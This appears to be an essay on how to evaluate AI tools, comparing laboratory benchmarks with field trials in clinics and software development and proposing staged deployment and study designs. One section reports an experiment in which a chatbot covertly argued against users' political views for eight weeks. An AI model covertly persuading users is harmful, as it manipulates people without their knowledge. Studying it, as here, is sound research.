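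Rewarding researchers merely for deploying a system would not solve the problem. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that such rewards encourage them to "toss ML models over the fence" without finding out whether anyone benefits.

Developers have little reason to pay for trials if customers buy without them. A trial may go badly, and if it goes well, competitors with similar products can cite it too. In the known cases, adoption came first. Penda used an earlier version of AI Consult in its clinics the year before the trial. NIHCM says the use of AI scribes is growing rapidly, but its study of their effect on billing was planned only for 2026. It is plausible that hospitals and companies seldom ask for field evidence before they buy, but figures on how often they do are hard to find.

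Buyers and regulators could encourage more field studies by asking for field evidence, but a regulator can do so only for products within its remit, and AI Consult was outside it. Funders can pay for trials that developers will not. EVAH does this, but it requires evidence from validation studies first. This is sensible, since nobody should test an inaccurate model on patients, but it means that laboratory studies would outnumber field studies even if everyone had the right incentives.

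### Are trials of outdated models worth their cost?

A hospital choosing among this year's models may doubt that a trial of GPT-4o is useful. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better. METR's developer trials support this doubt, since they found a slowdown at first and an apparent speedup within a year.

But a field study measures more than a model's accuracy. In Nigeria, the model could not point out signs of anaemia that the health worker had not written down, and a better model reading the same notes would have the same difficulty. In Kenya, officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts. A more accurate model will not help much if officers continue to ignore it, though they might trust it more after a few months of good advice.

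How managers introduce a tool can matter as much as the model. Korom and colleagues write that their results required a tool that fitted the clinicians' routine and an effort to encourage its use. The reduction in treatment errors was much larger after that effort began, although the tool was the same. Findings about workflow may therefore still hold after a model is replaced, but they may not apply to a clinic whose managers do less to promote the tool.

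Favourable results probably remain valid for longer than disappointing ones. If clinicians achieved better outcomes with an old model, they will probably do so with a more accurate one, unless they stop checking its advice. A disappointing result may change with the next release if the old model gave wrong advice, but probably not if clinicians did not read the advice. Trials that record what clinicians saw and did are therefore more useful years later than trials that record only the outcome.

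Once a team has the approvals, the follow-up staff and a way to switch the tool on for some clinicians, it can also reuse them to test the next model at lower cost. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designing trials so that the model can be replaced.

A trial could settle the dispute by randomly assigning clinicians in the same clinics to an old model, a new model or none. If the new model scores much higher on written cases but patients do equally well with both, conditions in the clinic are limiting the benefit, and older trials remain informative. If patients do better with the new model, older trials will go out of date about as fast as the models do. METR's pilot made this kind of comparison for a fixed research task, and people with the newer model worked 1.8 times as fast. That result favours the sceptics, but the task was laboratory-style and didn't involve persuading patients or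 waiting for blood tests.

Researchers can run a cheaper test when a clinic replaces its model. They can use the clinic's logs to check whether staff follow more of the advice afterwards, and ask physicians to rate a sample of advice from before and after to check whether it improved. If staff follow the same share of the advice through several replacements, a hospital has good reason to rely on an old trial's findings about how staff use advice.

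## How can laboratory and field evidence be combined?

Field trials are expensive and often test models that developers have since replaced. Researchers could avoid some of these trials if they could predict field results from laboratory results, either directly or with a correction.

### How well do laboratory effects predict field effects?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from psychology. In 1999, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman collected 38 pairs of average effects, each with one effect from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same topic, such as whether anonymity makes people more aggressive. The correlation between the two was 0.73. In 2012, Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* (Fradera,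 2012) reports that the overall correlation was again about 0.7, but was 0.89 in occupational psychology and 0.53 in social psychology.

In 30 of Mitchell's 217 pairs, the field effect ran in the opposite direction to the laboratory effect. This happened in only about 3% of the pairs from occupational psychology (2 of 71), compared with about 19% of those from other subfields. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell argues that this is because occupational psychologists try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to produce the same feelings by different means.

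Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ in size. In the 1999 data, the effect of violent media on aggression was 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.42 in the field. If every field effect were exactly half the laboratory effect, the correlation would still be 1. A hospital could use such a correlation to choose the more promising of two tools, but not to calculate how much time either would save.

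Pairs of laboratory and field studies may also overstate how well laboratory results match field results. Coppock and Green (2015) examined social science experiments run in parallel in both settings and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field results. They warn that researchers assemble such pairs ad hoc and publish results selectively.

These correlations may not apply to language models. The psychologists compared averages of many studies, in which the quirks of single studies partly cancel out, but a hospital usually has only one or two trials of the tool it wants to buy. Setting difficult goals also remains the same intervention over decades of research, whereas the model in a field trial is often a different version from the one in the laboratory. Finally, nothing in these comparisons corresponds to a benchmark, because a benchmark has no human participants.

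The most direct evidence on language models concerns programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of coding assistants. Its measure of effect was Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not clearly different from zero. As a possible explanation, Maier and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks are shorter, more structured and require less knowledge of existing code.

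Part of this gap may come from the unit of measurement. Suppose an assistant saves 20 minutes on tasks that take 100 minutes on average. If everyone in a laboratory does the same task and the standard deviation is 25 minutes, *g* is 0.8. In a company where tasks vary widely and the standard deviation is 80 minutes, the same saving gives a *g* of 0.25. The comparison also rests on only seven laboratory studies, three from companies and four from open-source projects.

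Percentages avoid the problem with the unit and show a smaller gap between laboratory and field results. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of many kinds of work, puts productivity gains at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument

Laboratory and field studies often differ in more than their setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

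Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

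This is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind has little effect. But it does not show that laboratory effects are 21 times too large, because the two treatments also differed in openness and intensity. The open conversation was entirely about changing the person's mind, while the covert arguments appeared only when the topic came up, which may have been rare.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The average effect is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average change among them. If the covert arguments were as convincing as the open conversation, an average of 1 point would mean that only about 5% of users received them (1 / 21). If all users received them, the arguments were weak. The averages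 fit both explanations, but a fourth group, assigned to one conversation about the policy in which the chatbot argued covertly, would help to distinguish between them.

### Correcting for the mix of tasks

A similar calculation can correct a laboratory result when the laboratory used an unrealistic mix of tasks. If *s* is each type of task's share of the work in the field and *e* is the model's effect on that type, the field effect is

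*s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

Suppose developers finish self-contained tasks in 50% less time with a model, but need 10% more time for tasks that require a lot of knowledge about the project. Suppose also that a laboratory experiment used mostly self-contained tasks, while most of a company's work requires project knowledge.

| | Change in time with the model | Share in the laboratory | Share in the field |
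|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks | −50% | 80% | 20% |
| Context-heavy tasks | +10% | 20% | 80% |
| Average change | | −38% | −2% |

The laboratory average is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 10 = −38, or 38% less time. With the company's mix, the average is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 10 = −2, or 2% less time, even though the model is equally good in both cases.

Pooled averages need the same correction. Coupé and Wu's *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (2025) combined estimates from 41 papers and found an average productivity gain of about 17%. That average reflects the tasks researchers chose to study rather than the work of any particular company.

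The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal baseline times.** If the shares are counts of tasks, both types must take equally long without the model. If context-heavy tasks take three times as long, the company's total time rises by about 5% instead of falling by 2%. Using shares of working hours avoids this problem.
- **Effects that do not change with the setting.** If self-contained tasks take only 30% less time at work, perhaps because colleagues have to review the code, the average becomes 2% more time.
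- **Similar tasks within each type.** The context-heavy tasks in the laboratory may be easier than the company's, and some kinds of work may be missing from the laboratory altogether.
- **A stable mix.** Developers who get a model may start to choose different tasks.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because the laboratory has the least data on the tasks that are most common in the field. If the laboratory used 80 self-contained tasks and 20 context-heavy ones, the standard errors of the two effects might be 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points. The standard error of the average would then be 5 points with the laboratory's mix and 9 points with the company's. With the company's mix, the 95% confidence interval around the 2% saving would run from about 20% less time to 16% more. A researcher who knows the company's mix in advance should therefore test more context-heavy tasks.

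A field study can supply each type of task's share of the work, for example from time sheets or a project's list of open issues. Chatbot logs are a poor substitute because they show only the work that people bring to the chatbot. A small field experiment can then test the forecast based on these shares and the laboratory results. If its results clearly differ from the forecast, the laboratory and the workplace differ in more than their mix of tasks.

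### From a benchmark to routine use

A hospital can use cheap studies to eliminate bad tools before it pays for expensive studies. It should set the requirements for each stage before seeing the results.

| Stage | What researchers do | What they should show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score the model against known answers | It is accurate enough on cases like the hospital's, with tolerable false alarms at the local base rate |
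| Expert judgment | Have specialists rate its advice without knowing the source | Harmful advice is rare, and the specialists agree well enough for their ratings to be informative |
| Silent running | Run it on current cases without showing staff the output | It still works with incomplete records, responds in time and does not produce too many alerts |
| Limited rollout | Let a few clinicians use it and overrule it | Clinicians use it, catch most of its mistakes and have time to do so |
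| Randomised trial | Compare groups with and without access | The benefit is large enough to justify the cost, without unacceptable harm |
| Monitoring | Track use, errors and outcomes after adoption | Results stay within agreed limits, or the hospital suspends the tool |

Silent running comes between laboratory data and real use. The model receives each patient's record as it comes in, with the gaps and delays of ordinary work, but only the researchers see its advice. They can count how many alerts a doctor would have received per shift and compare the advice with what later happened. If most alerts are false alarms, the hospital learns this before any doctor relies on the tool.

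Later events do not always show whether the model was right. If the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, but the doctor independently treats the problem and the patient recovers, the prediction looks false. The researchers also have to decide in advance what to do if the model's output reveals a dangerous mistake. They may have an ethical duty to tell the doctor, but the run would then no longer be silent for that patient.

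A limited rollout can reveal awkward software and common errors, but it is too small to rule out rare, serious harm. Staff who volunteer for it may also be more careful or enthusiastic than their colleagues.

For eye care, Zhang and colleagues propose a version of this programme with three phases:

1. Researchers test models on a public benchmark of exam questions, eye images and short cases. A program scores the answers, so a new version can be tested within hours.
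2. They compare the model's output on old patient records with known outcomes or the opinions of expert panels.
3. They introduce the model into the clinic, first silently, then as a pilot in which a human can always overrule it, and finally in a randomised trial that monitors harm as it happens.

Zhang and colleagues would allow routine use of a model only after a successful randomised trial. That is a reasonable rule for a new kind of tool, but requiring another trial for every update would be too slow. They also set no pass marks, so two hospitals could follow the same plan and disagree about whether a model was ready for the next phase.

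After an update, a hospital could repeat the benchmark, the expert ratings and a short silent run, which test the model itself. It would need a new trial if the update changed how people use the tool, for instance by letting it order medical tests instead of only suggesting them.

Monitoring shouldn't depend only on users' ratings, which were scarce in the hospital that Unell and colleagues studied. Experts can also review a random sample of answers. If 2% of answers are harmful, reviewers who can recognise them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150.

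### Faster and cheaper field experiments

In a stepped rollout, every group eventually gets the tool, in a random order. Managers may find this easier to accept than a permanent control group, and it suits a hospital that can train only a few clinics at a time. With three groups and four periods, no group has the tool in the first period, and one more group gets it in each later period until all three have it in the fourth.

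The researchers can directly compare groups with and without the tool only in the two middle periods, so they must adjust carefully for other changes over time, such as a winter flu season. Once the last group has the tool, they have no control group for measuring long-term effects.

Model updates are a problem for any long trial. McKinney and colleagues recommend locking the model version, which gives a clear answer about that version. This works well for a trial that lasts a few weeks, but by the end of a year-long trial, nobody may still want to use the locked version.

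Researchers can instead test a service that the hospital keeps up to date. The plan specifies when updates may happen and which tests a new version must pass, and the researchers record which version produced each piece of advice. The trial can then show whether offering the updated service helped on average. Estimates for each version are less precise. If two versions each cover half of the patients, the standard error for either one is about 40% larger than for both together.

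### Six alternatives to METR's developer trial

METR had trouble with its second trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One told METR that working without it was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In February 2026, METR listed six other ways to study how AI affects developers' work.

Shorter, more intensive experiments might keep more participants, especially if they pay better. A developer who won't give up AI for months may agree to give it up for a week. Paying fifty developers $150 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $300,000, compared with $100,000 at the $50 an hour METR paid in its second trial. But a week is too short to measure learning or later maintenance, and developers may postpone the tasks they most want to do with AI until the week is over.

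When researchers fix the tasks in advance, developers cannot withhold the work they would hate to do by hand. Researchers can make these tasks more realistic by drawing them at random from a project's past work and restoring the code to its earlier state. However, the project's own developers may remember the solution, while outsiders lack the knowledge of the project that made its developers slower or faster. Developers can still refuse to take part.

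If a trial randomises developers instead of tasks, each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. It is then harder for developers to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, and the design has less statistical power. If the standard deviation of developers' output is as large as the average, a trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change. If the trial also measures everyone's output beforehand, and this has a correlation of 0.7 with their later output, about 200 per group are enough.

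The other three options do not require anyone to give up AI:

- **Observational data** are plentiful. METR notes that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Such a figure measures use, not benefit.
- **Questionnaires** are cheap and can ask about many kinds of work. Their weakness is that people often misjudge the time they save, although METR hopes that better questions and records of how people spend their time will help.
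- **Evaluations of agents working alone** can keep pace with new models. They leave out the time that people spend giving instructions, checking the work and fitting it into a larger project.

No single option replaces the original trial, but the options have some different weaknesses. If a fixed-task experiment and a trial that randomises developers both find a large time saving, the choice of tasks is probably not the only reason. Agreement is weaker evidence when the studies share a weakness, such as losing the same enthusiastic developers.

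### Which design fits which question?

The cheapest adequate study design depends on the decision it will inform. A developer choosing between two prompts may need only a benchmark, while a hospital that expects a model to help patients recover faster needs to measure recovery. The table assumes that researchers carry out each design well.

| Question | Cheapest design that can answer it |
|---|---|
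| Can the model solve problems with known answers? | Benchmark with new or secret questions |
| Are its letters, reports or plans good enough? | Blinded expert ratings of a sample |
| Can an agent fail dangerously in an unusual situation? | Sandbox test with simulated users |
| How many false alarms would it produce in this hospital? | Silent running on consecutive cases |
| Does access to it help people do a particular task? | Randomised experimental simulation |
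| What do people use it for? | Usage logs, with a survey for use outside the logged product |
| Does it save staff time in their normal work? | Short randomised field experiment or stepped rollout |
| Does a new version help users more than the old one? | Field experiment that randomly assigns the two versions |
| Do patients recover better? | Randomised trial with enough high-risk patients and follow-up |
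| Has its use changed pay or hours across an occupation? | Surveys linked to administrative records, with a credible comparison group |
| Does it cause rare harm after adoption? | Monitoring with incident reports and random checks |
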